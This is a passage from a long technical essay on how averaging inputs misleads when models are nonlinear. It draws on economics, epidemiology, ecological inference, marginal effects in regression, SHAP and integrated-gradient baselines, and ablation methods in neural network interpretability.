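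Real households do not meet this condition, but many macroeconomic models still treat all consumers as one "representative" individual whose choices match the group's total. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified. Even if every consumer is perfectly rational, he notes, total demand is guaranteed to share only a few weak properties with individual demand: it is continuous, respects the overall budget, and depends only on relative prices. The group may choose x over y in one situation and y over x in another, which no single rational consumer would do.

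Even if a representative individual matches the group's choices, a policy that affects people differently can break the match. Kirman cites a study of limits on borrowing to buy shares, which bind only some investors. The investor who represented the group before a change in the limits no longer does so afterwards, so the model predicts the wrong effect. A mean activation can fail in the same way. In the logistic example, it gave the correct mean score before the push but not after it.

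The representative individual may also have preferences that nobody in the group shares. Kirman describes a 1984 example by Michael Jerison, with two consumers who each receive a fixed share of total income. The representative individual chooses exactly what the two consumers choose in total, but prefers situation a to situation b, while both consumers prefer b to a. A government that chose a because the representative individual prefers it would make both consumers worse off.

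Later work supports Kirman's scepticism. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a group has a representative who inherits the structure of its members' preferences only under strong restrictions, such as everyone's utility being linear in what they receive. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households and tried to explain its totals as the decisions of a single household. That household needed unstable or non-concave preferences, which none of the simulated households had.

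### Pure specification bias in epidemiology

The closest parallel to a nonlinear network comes from studies of disease and environmental exposure, where each person's risk is a nonlinear function of exposure. Epidemiologists often assume that a person with exposure x has a risk proportional to exp(bx). If they have only area averages, they may apply the same formula to an area's mean exposure. Sander Greenland called the resulting error pure specification bias, because it arises even without confounding or measurement error.

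Wakefield, drawing on a 1987 paper by Richardson, Stücker and Hémon, gives an exact result for exposures that are normally distributed within an area, with mean m and variance s²:

E[exp(bx)] = exp(bm + b²s²/2).

The average risk is higher than the risk at the mean exposure, as Jensen's inequality requires, by a factor of exp(b²s²/2). If the variance s² is the same in every area, this factor cancels when we divide one area's risk by another's, and the estimate of b is correct. If we subtract instead, the factor remains, so with b = 1 and s² = 1 the difference in average risk between two areas is 1.65 times the difference in risk at their mean exposures.

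Wakefield considers a constant variance unlikely, since areas with a higher mean exposure usually have a wider spread too. Suppose the variance is c times the mean. The average risk is then exp((b + cb²/2)m), so a comparison of areas gives a slope of b + cb²/2 instead of b. With b = 1 and a variance equal to the mean, the average risk is

exp(m + m/2) = exp(1.5m),

and the apparent slope is 1.5. Raising one person's exposure by one unit multiplies that person's risk by 2.7, but average risk is 4.5 times as high in an area with a mean of 2 as in an area with a mean of 1.

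For a protective exposure, the bias weakens the apparent effect and can reverse it. With b = −1, the apparent slope is −0.5 if the variance equals the mean, zero if it is twice the mean, and +0.5 if it is three times the mean. Wakefield suggests that this bias may explain why a study of magnesium in drinking water and deaths from heart attacks found no protective effect. Magnesium levels varied substantially within the study's areas.

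The formula also assumes that the exposure is normally distributed. A lognormal distribution, which has a much longer upper tail, fits many environmental exposures better. For a harmful exposure of this kind, the expected value of exp(bx) is infinite, so no correction based on the mean and variance can be right.

Lee and Sarran (2015), in *Controlling for unmeasured confounding and spatial misalignment in long‐term air pollution*, measured the bias in simulations based on 323 English local authorities. They generated 500 data sets for each scenario and fitted a standard model to the area averages. For a realistic effect, in which an extra 2 micrograms of pollution per cubic metre raised risk by 5%, the average error was below 1%. When the same increase raised risk by 50% and the spread of pollution increased with its mean, the standard model overestimated the effect by 17–21%. When the spread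 was unrelated to the mean, the error was at most about 1%, even for the large effect. A model that averaged risks instead of exposures had almost no bias in any scenario.

The formula gives a bias of cb/2 as a fraction of the true slope, so the relative bias is small when the effect is weak (small b). In a network, b corresponds to how steeply the score responds to the activation, not to the size of the push. A tiny push can therefore still have a large relative error, as it did in the logistic example.

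### Averaged learning curves

Psychologists faced a similar question when they plotted the average progress of a group of learners. William Estes asked in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) which families of curves keep their form when averaged.

If each learner's parameters enter the formula linearly, the average curve has the same form as the individual curves, and its parameters are the averages of theirs. This is true of straight lines, polynomials and curves such as y = p + q log t. In other families, the average curve keeps the form but its parameters are harder to interpret. If each learner follows y = pqt, the average is still a straight line, but its slope is the mean of the products pq, which generally differs from the product of the means. In still other families, such as exponential curves with different rates, the average curve has a different form.

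Suppose each learner's error rate after t trials is exp(−kt), with k = 0.1 for half of the group and k = 1 for the other half. After ten trials, the average error rate is 18%, but a learner with the average k of 0.55 would have an error rate of 0.4%. The average curve is not exponential for any value of k. It falls quickly while the fast learners improve and then very slowly, so a researcher might conclude that each person learns in two stages. Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. If every learner jumps from complete failure to complete success, but on different trials, the group's average success rate rises gradually.

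The average curve is still right for questions about the group, such as how many errors a class will make on trial ten. The curve at the average parameters may better show the shape of an individual's progress. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* uses the example of five people whose error rates rise equally steeply with the difficulty of a problem, but from different starting points because their abilities differ. The slope of the average curve at any difficulty is the average of the five individual slopes. Because these do not all peak at the same difficulty, the average curve is never as steep as an individual curve at its steepest. An S-shaped curve drawn at the average ability has the correct steepness but gives the wrong number of errors for the group.

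### The choice of groups

The results also depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem and distinguish the effect of the areas' size from the effect of their borders.

In Robinson's table, correlations are stronger for nine divisions than for 48 states. Gehlke and Biehl had reported in 1934 that correlations tend to grow with the size of the areas. Robinson's explanation is that merging areas makes each one more mixed. This raises the correlation within areas, which lowers the ecological correlation, but it also reduces the share of the variance that lies between areas, which raises the ecological correlation by more.

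The way individuals are grouped can change even the sign of the slope. For example, if four people A, B, C and D have (x, y) values of (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 2), the best-fitting line across individuals has a slope of 0.6. Pairing A with B and C with D gives group means of (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and a slope of +1. Pairing A with C and B with D gives group means of (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a slope of −1. Pairing A with D and B with C gives both groups means of (1.5, 1.5), so the relation disappears.

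Smaller, more uniform groups reduce the bias that comes from curvature. *Modelling the impact of MAUP on environmental drivers for Schistosoma japonicum prevalence*, a study of a parasitic infection, notes that pure specification bias decreases as exposure within each area becomes more homogeneous. The study therefore used environmental data from the cities within each district instead of from the whole district. Interpretability researchers can cluster their inputs before averaging, but the clusters have to be uniform in the relevant activation. Grouping by topic may leave that activation as spread out as before.

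### Recovering individual relations from group totals

Some researchers have tried to undo the averaging. Courts in the United States often need to know whether voters of different races support different candidates, but a secret ballot yields only totals for each district. If a fraction X of a district's voters are Black, and a candidate has the support of a fraction B₁ of Black voters and B₂ of the others, the candidate's total share is

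Y = B₁X + B₂(1 − X).

X and Y are known, which leaves two unknowns and one equation per district.

Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953 that the equation still limits B₁ and B₂, because both must lie between 0 and 1. If 60% of voters are Black and the candidate wins 30% of the vote, at most half of the Black voters could have supported the candidate. These bounds require no further assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful.

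Leo Goodman's method, published in the same year, fits a straight line to Y against X across districts and extends it to X = 1, an imaginary district where everyone is Black. The line's height there is the estimate of B₁. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, state that for this to work, any variation in B₁ and B₂ between districts must be unrelated to the district's racial composition and size. They compare this assumption to random assignment in an experiment.

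The 1968 presidential election shows what happens when the assumption fails. George Wallace ran on a segregationist platform, and in a survey only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, so the line gives roughly the right answer. In North Carolina, he did better in counties with more Black residents, so the line wrongly implies that Black voters were among his main supporters. Kuriwaki and McCartan attribute the reversal to white voters, who supported Wallace more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black.

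Gary King's 1997 method combines the bounds with the regression, as he acknowledges in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*. It assumes that every district's pair (B₁, B₂) comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, and finds the most likely pair that satisfies the district's equation. This produces an estimate for every district and rules out impossible values such as negative support. But Kuriwaki and McCartan show that the model also assumes that B₁ and B₂ are unrelated to racial composition, so it has no more protection against the North Carolina problem than Goodman's.

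They show how fragile both methods are by simulating 20 districts in which the true B₁ is 0.508. Goodman's method estimates 0.509 and King's 0.511. Adding one unusual district raises the true value only to 0.53, but Goodman's estimate is then more than 40 percentage points too high, and King's is not much better. Including a variable that identifies the unusual district brings the regression estimate back to 0.51. In real elections, the right variable may be hard to use. For example, the share of a county's population that was enslaved in 1860 might account for white support for Wallace, but it is so closely correlated with the present Black share that the regression has little independent variation to use. On real data sets with known answers, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that all the methods tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote, even when extra variables improved the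 estimates.

The statistician David Freedman had a more basic objection, that a rival model can fit the same totals equally well. *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* (1991), which he co-wrote, proposed a "neighbourhood model" in which people in the same district vote alike whatever their race. Suppose a candidate's share rises in a straight line from 20% in districts with no Black voters to 80% in districts where all voters are Black. Goodman's method gives an estimate of 80% support among Black voters and 20% among others in every district. The neighbourhood model gives 50% for both groups in an evenly mixed district. When Freedman and colleagues tested King's method in 1998 on data with known answers, its estimates were far from the truth and its diagnostic checks were unreliable. The neighbourhood model was more accurate.

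*Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* disputes the claim that totals can never separate the two models, and proposes a more general regression that tests one against the other. That test still relies on its own assumptions about how support varies between districts. Wakefield concludes in *Ecologic Studies Revisited* that only adding data on individuals can remove the bias without uncheckable assumptions.

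### What applies to networks

An interpretability researcher can always get the individual data by running the network on any input, as often as needed. The individual effects are missing only if the researcher decides not to compute or keep them. Bounds and regressions on totals are a last resort for people who cannot observe individuals, as when votes are cast by secret ballot. For a network, even a modest random sample of individual runs gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, with a margin of error that the researcher can calculate.

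Interventions also remove the kind of confounding that misled observers of North Carolina. If a researcher only compares inputs with high and low activations, other features of the text may influence both the activation and the output. Changing the activation while holding the input fixed rules this out. The network's response can still be nonlinear and vary by context, so pure specification bias and Theil's covariance can both remain.

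A researcher who runs a network on a mean activation computes F(ā) exactly, but goes wrong by reading it as the average outcome, E[F(a)]. An epidemiologist makes the reverse error by reading observed average outcomes as the response of a person with the average exposure. With b = 1 and a variance equal to the mean, the epidemiologist finds a slope of 1.5 where the individual slope is 1. The network researcher would find the individual slope but miss that average outcomes rise with a slope of 1.5.

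The defence of group-level relations is weaker for networks. A state's school laws affect everyone who lives there, but a language model ordinarily processes each text separately, so the average activation over a dataset affects a run only when a researcher inserts it, as in mean ablation, or builds a steering vector from it.

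## Nonlinear regression: the marginal effect at the mean and the average marginal effect

A researcher who fits a regression to survey answers has every record and every coefficient, but still has to choose between the effect at the mean and the average effect. Applied statisticians have compared the two for decades, mostly in models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone will vote. These models have only one nonlinear step, so it is easy to trace why the two effects differ.

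### Three ways to report an effect

A probit model multiplies each of a person's characteristics by a coefficient, adds the results into an index η, and converts the index into a probability Φ(η). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function that logistic regression uses instead. The marginal effect of characteristic k is the rate at which the probability changes as that characteristic increases:

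marginal effect = βₖ φ(η).

Here βₖ is the coefficient, and φ, the bell-shaped normal density, is the slope of Φ. The coefficient is the same for everyone, but the slope depends on η, which depends on all of a person's characteristics. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the marginal effect is the predicted probability with a "yes" minus the predicted probability with a "no".

*Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions* (Williams, 2012) explains three ways to summarise these effects. For the marginal effect at the mean, the researcher averages every characteristic over the sample and computes one effect at those averages. For the average marginal effect, the researcher computes an effect for each person from that person's own characteristics, then averages the effects. For a marginal effect at a representative value, the researcher chooses a value, such as an age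 of 70, and computes the effect there. *A formal framework for generalized reporting methods in parametric settings* (2022) treats the marginal effect at the mean as a special case of the marginal effect at a representative value, with the sample mean as the chosen value. The names vary by field. *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* uses "conditional" for the method that sets the other variables to their means and "marginal" for the method that averages over all observations.

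### A probit example

Suppose the probability is Φ(2x), and x is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1. The effect at the mean is 2φ(2m). The average effect also has an exact formula. Φ(2x) is the probability that a standard normal noise term e is less than 2x. Across all cases, 2x − e has mean 2m and variance 4 + 1 = 5, so the average probability is Φ(2m/√5). Raising m shifts every x by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to m is the average effect:

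average effect = (2/√5) φ(2m/√5).

| Mean of x | Probability at the mean | Effect at the mean | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.99997 | 0.0003 | 0.072 |

With a mean of 0, the effect at the mean is more than twice the average effect, because the mean is on the steepest part of the curve and many cases are on the flat ends. With a mean of 2, the effect at the mean is about 270 times smaller than the average effect, because the mean is on the flat top and the 16% of cases with x below 1 produce 91% of the average effect. The effect at the mean, 0.0003, still describes the typical case well, since about half of the cases have a smaller effect. The average effect, 0.072, is correct for the population as a whole but far larger than the effect in most cases.

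Hanmer and Kalkan (2013), in *Behind the Curve*, urged political scientists to report average effects. Their *Supplemental Information* gives a rule for the direction of the error. For an index with mean μ and variance s², the second-order expansion becomes

average effect ≈ βₖ [ φ(μ) + ½ φ″(μ) s² ].

For the normal density, φ″(μ) = φ(μ)(μ² − 1), which is negative when μ is between −1 and 1. The effect at the mean is therefore too large when the predicted probability at the mean is between 16% and 84%, and too small outside that range. For logistic regression the range is 21% to 79%. Hanmer and Kalkan call these limits approximate, and they can be quite inaccurate when the data are widely spread. In the example, the upper limit is 92%.

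Models of counts, such as the number of strikes in a year, often use the exponential function instead of an S-shaped curve. Hanmer and Kalkan note that the average effect is then always larger than the effect at the mean. This is because the slope of an exponential is convex. If the index is normally distributed with variance s², the ratio of the average effect to the effect at the mean is exp(s²/2), the same factor as in pure specification bias.

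The marginal effect also poorly predicts the effect of a large change. When the mean of x is 0, the slope there is 0.80, but raising x from 0 to 1 increases the probability by only 0.48. Adding 1 to x in every case raises the probability by 0.31 on average. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend computing the change in prediction for a full step instead of a derivative. This avoids the linear approximation error that attribution patching makes on a single input, but the researcher still has to choose between computing the change at the mean and averaging it over the real cases.

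### Hanmer and Kalkan's evidence

Hanmer and Kalkan reviewed the articles that used such models and were published in three leading political science journals in 2006. They found that 68% reported effects for an average case and 1% reported average effects. Most of the rest did not explain their method or gave only coefficients.

To measure the difference, they fitted a probit model to the choices of 383 voters in the 2004 US presidential election. Their average case was a white 48-year-old woman, politically independent and moderate, with an associate's degree and an income of $45,000–50,000. They had already replaced the means of yes-or-no variables with the most common value, so such a person could exist, but nobody in the survey matched the description. The model gave this woman a 60% chance of voting for George W. Bush. The average prediction over real respondents was 51%, which was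 also Bush's share of the popular vote. (A probit model's average prediction nearly always matches the share in its own sample, so the agreement mostly reflects a representative sample.)

The effects differed more than the predictions. Changing a voter's view of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" reduced support for Bush by 17 percentage points for the average case, but by an average of only 4 points across real voters. Many real voters were strong partisans on the flat ends of the curve, where their view of the economy made little difference.

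Hanmer and Kalkan also ran simulations with known coefficients. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each, with three variables affecting the outcome. For a variable with a coefficient of 1, the effect at the mean was 0.400 and the average effect was 0.230. When they set the correlation between this variable and another to 0.8, the index spread more widely and the average effect fell to 0.205, but the effect at the mean did not change.

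The two effects still differed with 100,000 observations, when the effect at the mean was 0.399 and the average effect was 0.230. In a second model, whose mean was further out on the curve, the effect at the mean was smaller than the average effect, at 0.078 compared with 0.135. A large sample reduces the random error in each estimate, but the two estimates converge to different values. William Greene's widely used econometrics textbook claimed in 2003 that the two effects become equivalent in large samples, and Greene corrected this in the 2008 edition.

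The average effect was also more stable in the simulations when the researchers left out a variable that was uncorrelated with the others. The effect at the mean fell from 0.400 to about 0.303, while the average effect changed by only 0.001. Omitting such a variable shrinks the other coefficients, which makes the curve less steep but also narrows the spread of the index, so the average effect barely changes. The average effect is no longer stable if the missing variable is correlated with the others. At a correlation of 0.5, one omission doubled another variable's average effect. These results are not a reason to prefer the average effect in a network, because the researcher runs the actual function and has no coefficients to estimate.

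Feltham (2026), in *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl*, argues that many researchers used the effect at the mean because software was slow and the average effect requires a calculation for every observation. Hanmer and Kalkan doubt that computing power was the reason, since Rosenstone and Wolfinger had computed average effects in 1978, and point instead to popular programs that used the mean by default. According to Williams, an older Stata command offered only the effect at the mean. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle in regression, where Feltham's software computes average effects and their standard errors for 500,000 observations, but it is still a serious one in a network with billions of activations to test.

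### A mean that describes nobody

Williams's main example predicts diabetes from race, sex and age in a US health survey of 10,335 people. The mean person is 47.6 years old, 52.5% female and 10.5% Black, which describes nobody in the data because each person is recorded as either male or female. For this mean person, being Black instead of white raises the risk of diabetes by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points on average across the sample.

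Averaging variables separately can break a fixed relation between them. Researchers often include both age and age squared in a model. In the diabetes data, the square of the mean age is about 2,263, but the mean of age squared is 2,559, so no single age fits both averages. In an example from Williams, an older Stata command set age to 70 but left age squared at its sample mean, and predicted a 37% risk of diabetes. With the correct square of 4,900, the prediction was 10%. A mean activation has the same problem if some of its coordinates are nonlinear functions of others.

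The mean may also be far from any data. In a regression, predictions there depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because two models that fit the observed cases equally well can disagree where there are no data. A network's output at a mean activation can be computed exactly, but the network was trained only on activations that real inputs produce, so that output may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real inputs.

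Averaging over real cases does not guarantee a realistic comparison either, because the change itself may be implausible. Few voters switch from strong Democrat to strong Republican, so Hanmer and Kalkan recommend testing smaller changes or only the people for whom the change is reasonable. *Behind the curve and beyond* proposes a refinement of their method concerning the values assigned to the variable under study. An oversized steering vector may also be an implausible change, even when a researcher tests it on thousands of real prompts.

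### Weighting effects by the observed distribution

Political scientists often want to know how one variable's effect depends on another, so they add an interaction term, the product of the two variables, to a nonlinear model. In *Taking Distributions Seriously*, Zhirnov, Moral and Sedashov (2022) found such terms in 408 of 899 articles with nonlinear models. Researchers commonly present the result by holding the first variable at its overall mean and plotting its effect against the second, but values near that mean may be rare at some levels of the second variable.

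In their example, a simplified model of foreign investment and industrial strikes, the marginal effect of logged investment on the probability of a strike in a strongly autocratic country is 0.003 if the country receives $10 million and 0.099 if it receives $4 billion. The effect in autocracies therefore depends on how much investment they actually receive.

An ordinary average effect may still include combinations of democracy and investment that never occur. To find the effect at a given level of democracy, standard software assigns that level to every country, as a partial dependence plot would, and averages over all the investment levels in the sample. Zhirnov and colleagues instead divide the sample into bins by level of democracy, compute the effect for each case from its own values, and average within each bin. They call the result the distribution-weighted average marginal effect,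 because common combinations count for more than rare ones. To get a margin of error, they repeat the calculation with many sets of coefficients drawn from the model's estimated uncertainty.

This method changed some published conclusions. One study examined how the approach of an election affects whether Republican members of the US House vote against their party's majority. At the mean number of days before an election, the effect was statistically insignificant regardless of the district's partisan balance. The mean fell between a range of dates with a negative effect and a range with a positive one. The distribution-weighted averages, however, were significant in the more competitive districts.

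In other cases the shortcut did no harm. A study of voter registration used the mean deadline of 25 days before the election, although no observation had that value. Its conclusions about which effects were significant still held. In a study of party alliances, the mean level of political polarisation was close to most of the data, and the effect at the mean was typical.

### When the two nearly coincide

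Zhirnov and colleagues expect both methods to lead to similar conclusions if a variable's distribution is symmetric, has one peak and changes little across circumstances. The numbers can still differ under these conditions, as they do in the probit example with a mean of 0.

The spread of the index matters more. For a probit model with a normally distributed index centred on zero, the effect at the mean is √(1 + s²) times the average effect, where s is the standard deviation of the index. It is therefore about 4% too large when s is 0.3 and 41% too large when s is 1. The same spread causes a larger error further out on the curve. If the index has a mean of 4 and s is 0.3, the effect at the mean is 46% too small.

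The shortcut is also fairly safe if all the cases are on a nearly straight part of the curve. When every predicted probability is between 30% and 70%, the slope of the probit curve varies by only about 13%, so the effect at the mean is at most 15% too large. Feltham points out that in a linear regression, the effect at the mean and the average effect are equal even with an interaction term, because the effect of one variable is then a linear function of the other.

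Some models are designed to make the effect at the mean meaningful. *NIMO* (2025) describes a neural model with an explicit linear part and separate nonlinear adjustments for each input. The paper supports using the effect at the mean for this model, but notes that it may not reflect a feature's real importance in an unconstrained nonlinear function. A language model is much closer to an unconstrained function than to NIMO.

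### The question before the method

Both methods were accurate in Hanmer and Kalkan's simulations, where the effect for the average case was 0.400 and the average effect was 0.230. Researchers therefore cannot choose between them on accuracy and must first decide what they will use the number for. Hanmer and Kalkan argue that political theories are about populations, such as the American electorate, and almost never about a person who is average on every variable. They accept a focus on one case if there is a reason for it, such as predicting Senator Hillary Clinton's vote on an immigration bill, but would still report the average effect alongside it.

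Williams notes that some researchers also object to the average marginal effect, because they see little sense in treating every man in a sample as a woman to measure the effect of sex. He thinks a bigger problem is that any single number hides variation. In the diabetes data, the average effect of being Black was 4.0 points, but individual effects ranged from 0.6 to 10.8. The effect was below one point at age 20 and almost nine at age 70, so Williams often prefers effects at several representative ages. Because positive and negative effects can also cancel, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing the effect for every case, using a decision tree to group cases with similar effects, and reporting each group's average.

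Sometimes only the average effect can be estimated. *Approximate Operator Inversion for Average Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models* (2026) studies data with repeated observations of the same people, each of whom has an unknown personal constant. A few observations per person may not be enough to determine each constant, but it can still be possible to estimate the average effect across people.

Researchers who report an average effect must also specify what it averages over. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, study a model of how social networks, such as friendships in a school, change one tie at a time. They propose separate averages for the observed networks, for the intermediate situations the model simulates between observations, and for the chance that a tie exists at the end of the period. For a language model, the corresponding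 choice is the dataset, since an average effect over sentences from one template may not hold for ordinary text.

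## Experiments that remove an input or a component

A marginal effect in a regression describes how the outcome changes with a small increase in one variable. Many attribution methods instead measure how a prediction would change if the model lacked a piece of information. Most models cannot run with a gap in their input, so the researcher has to fill it. They can use the average value, which takes one run, or run the model on many real values in turn and average the outputs, which can give a different answer.

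### From an expectation to a run at the mean

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features, such as a person's age or a pixel's brightness. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The researcher starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

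Suppose the known features have the values x_S and the missing ones are z. The expected prediction is the model's average output over cases that share the known values. This is hard to compute, because few cases in a dataset share several values exactly, so Lundberg and Lee offer two simplifications:

E[ f(x_S, z) | x_S ] ≈ E[ f(x_S, z) ] ≈ f(x_S, E[z]).

The step to the middle expression assumes that the features are independent, so the researcher can draw the missing values from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are. The step to the right-hand expression assumes that the model is linear, so one run with the missing features at their means can replace an average over many runs. Lundberg and Lee call both assumptions optional.

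A small example shows the effect each step can have. Let the model be f = (x₁ + x₂)², and suppose the two features are always equal, both +1 in half of the cases and both −1 in the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Average over matching cases | Average assuming independence | One run at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
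| Credit to each feature | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every real input scores 4, so neither feature explains this input's score, and both averages correctly give each feature no credit. The run at the mean gives each feature a credit of 2, because it compares the input with (0, 0), which never occurs and scores 0. The independence assumption also causes an error when one feature is known, because half of the combinations it includes, such as (1, −1), never occur. That error happens to cancel when we average over the two orders.

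Researchers disagree about whether the independence step is an error. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) develops more accurate estimates of the average over matching cases. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the average assuming independence is the better target. For example, if a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ is always a copy of x₁, using the average over matching cases gives x₂ half of the credit, while using the average assuming independence gives it none. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the disagreement as a choice between two purposes.

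Both sides average the model's outputs, so neither needs the linearity step. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, can avoid that step too by filling in the missing features from a sample of real cases and averaging the outputs. The shortcut is exact for a linear model, where the attribution for feature i, with weight wᵢ, is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). DeepLIFT is an older method for neural networks that compares each input with a reference input. Lundberg and Lee show that if the reference is the mean, DeepLIFT approximates SHAP under both assumptions.

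### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients avoids removing features one at a time. The researcher picks a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way. Feature i receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line).

The gradient at x alone can be misleading if the model's output has levelled off there, as in the flat parts of the logistic curve. Averaging the gradient along the line from x′ to x includes the steep part of the curve. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

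The baseline therefore determines what the attributions explain. With the mean input as the baseline, they add up to f(x) − f(E[X]). *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) proposed expected gradients, which averages the attributions over baselines drawn from the dataset, so that they add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. The two totals differ by the model's Jensen gap for every input. In the example above, integrated gradients from the mean gives each feature 2 and expected gradients gives each feature 0, the same numbers as in the table.

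*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) compares several baselines against a "neutral" prediction, such as the average outcome. A mean baseline can give the wrong total attribution. Expected gradients gives the right total if the model's average prediction equals the average outcome, although Hentschel would divide it among the features differently. He proposes averaging the attributions only over baselines that are real inputs with a neutral prediction. The researcher must not average the inputs themselves, because their mean generally does not have a neutral prediction.

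Any single baseline also gives zero importance to a feature that equals its baseline value, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal but receives no importance if the baseline is zero. With a mean baseline, average values receive no importance instead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a mean baseline on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables whose state circles around two lobes. All three variables received little importance near the centre, probably because states there are close to the baseline.

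The mean may also be unlike any real input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image. Averaging over real baselines only partly solves this problem, because a straight line between two photographs passes through blends of them that the model never saw in training.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 scores. They masked features in order of their attributions to test whether each method had found the most important ones. Expected gradients did better on 17 of the scores, but typically by only about 2%. The data had 60 features, and the outcome was a linear function of them plus noise. A model that learns a nearly linear function has a small Jensen gap, so the test could hardly have shown a large difference.

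In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared baselines on five real datasets, including credit card transactions and spam emails. They rescaled the continuous features to a mean of zero, so a baseline of zeros was also the mean for those features. The zero baseline performed about as well as one computed from the expectation of a sample of training cases. Baselines of uniform noise, or of the most distant possible input, usually did worse. The models were simple, with at most one hidden layer.

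On images, the 2020 baseline article found that averaging over training images was among the best choices for ranking individual pixels. Uniform noise also did well, unlike in Haug and colleagues' tests. All the methods performed similarly when the researchers removed a whole region around the centre of the highlighted pixels. The article did not identify a single best baseline.

These tests check how well a method ranks features, so they cannot detect attributions that are in the right order but have the wrong sizes. The Jensen gap changes the total but may leave the ranking unchanged. Using a mean baseline may therefore make little difference when the goal is only to find the most important features, but it may give very inaccurate estimates of how many points each feature contributed.

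Expected gradients takes more computation because it samples baselines as well as points along each line. Erion and colleagues draw a new baseline and a new point together, so each draw takes one gradient, and their attributions settled after 100–200 draws. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the benefit as less dependence on any single baseline and more stable results.

### Average curves and individual curves

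A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The researcher sets the feature to a value s in every case, leaves the other features z as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of s. Each point on the curve is E[f(s, z)], the same average that SHAP uses under independence when only one feature is known. Averaging the outputs avoids the error of running the model on the mean input, but the curve can still fail to match any individual case.

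Suppose a model's prediction is 5x when another feature z is positive and −5x when z is negative, and that z is 3 in half of the cases and −1 in the rest. The partial dependence plot for x is flat because the slopes of +5 and −5 cancel. A reader could conclude that x does not matter, although changing it by 1 moves every prediction by 5. A researcher who instead fixes z at its mean of 1 gets a slope of +5, which is correct for only half of the cases and differs from the average slope of 0.

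Individual conditional expectation curves solve this by skipping the final average. The researcher draws one line for each case, showing how its prediction would change with x while its other features stay fixed. In the example, half the lines rise and half fall, and the partial dependence plot is their average. The lines become hard to read when there are thousands, or when they start at very different heights. Shifting each line to start at zero makes the shapes easier to compare.

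Regional effect methods draw an average curve for each group of similar cases, much as Scholbeck and colleagues suggest for marginal effects. An algorithm chooses the groups by trying splits at different values of the other features and keeping the one that leaves the individual curves closest in shape to their group's average curve. It can then split each group again. Here it would split on the sign of z and produce two plots, with slopes of +5 and −5. This groups cases by how they respond, so it avoids the weakness of grouping by topic, but it can only split on features that the researcher has recorded.

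### Ways to ablate a component

The same choice arises inside a network when a researcher ablates an attention head or an MLP. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its activation on a random input. Two other methods are meant to avoid disrupting the rest of the network.

Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a matched prompt that differs only in the information under study. For the sentences about Mary and John, the matched prompt is the same sentence with other names. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation only slightly more principled than zero ablation, and recommend matched prompts because they isolate a specific difference. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that respond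 to any political leader or signal that the answer is a country. However, counterfactual ablation needs a matched prompt for every original prompt, which may be hard or impossible to construct for a more general behaviour.

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage. They measure damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the ablated model's predicted probabilities match the full model's and grows as they differ more. No formula gives the best constant, so they start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

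### Deleted information and misleading information

Li and Janson argue that an ablation can harm a prediction in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. The replacement value may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. This can make the network treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and so produce a state that never arose in training.

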